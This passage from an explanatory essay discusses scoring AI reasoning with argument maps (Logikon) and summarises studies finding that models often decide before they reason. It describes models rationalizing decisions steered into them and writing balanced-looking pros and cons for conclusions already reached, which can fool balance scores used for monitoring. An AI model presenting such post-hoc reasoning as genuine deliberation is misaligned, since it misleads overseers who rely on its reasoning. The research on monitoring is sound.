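Software can also check a list. Logikon, the project behind Betz's guide, offers a tool that turns a model's written reasoning into an argument map and scores it. Some scores measure the number of arguments, the number of central claims or the average strength of the arguments. Others measure balance, such as the ratio of pros to cons and the overall balance of support and attack. A third group measures presentation, such as how repetitive or ambiguous the reasoning is.

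In Logikon's sample output for a question about which of two text editors to choose, the map has a size of 13, three central claims and a balance of −0.23. The negative balance presumably means that the objections outweighed the support. The documentation describes the software as an early test version. When ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, checked the official repository in 2025, it listed the last change as September 2024.

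These scores could be useful for monitoring. If the average number of cons drops from four to one after a company updates its chatbot, the company should probably investigate. But a score near zero doesn't mean the model considered both sides fairly. Sometimes the evidence favors one side, and a fair list should reflect that. A model that has already decided on a repair can also write three good pros and three weak cons, and still score as perfectly balanced. A score based on the strength of each reason might reveal the difference, but only if the strength ratings are sound.

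There is good evidence that models sometimes decide before they reason. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models' decisions about whether to call a tool, an outside program such as a search engine. A simple classifier could predict the decision from a model's internal activity with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Altering that activity to push the model toward the opposite decision changed its behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the model often justified the new one in its reasoning instead of resisting it. If a model can do this for tool calls, it could presumably also write a balanced list of pros and cons for a decision it didn't reach by weighing them.

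Sarfati and colleagues found something similar when they made a larger version of their forecaster answer without any reasoning. On 67% of the main test questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was nearly the same. This doesn't prove that the reasoning played no part in the answers, since a quick guess and a careful calculation can both reach the right answer. But reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

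Harder questions seem to involve more real deliberation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what two large reasoning models wrote with their internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recalling a fact, the researchers could identify the final answer from this activity long before it was apparent in the text. On difficult science questions, they found signs of genuine reasoning. Written reversals also occurred almost entirely in responses where the model's internal state had shifted considerably, so they weren't just for show. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often commit to an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

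Counting reasons also treats a decisive reason the same as a useless one, and the text often doesn't show which is which. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step in a model's reasoning by having the model continue many times from just before and just after that step. In one geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, in almost the same words. The first check didn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, but the second found a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. When other language models read such reasoning and tried to identify the important steps, the more capable ones beat a simple baseline but still missed much of what the repeated runs had revealed.
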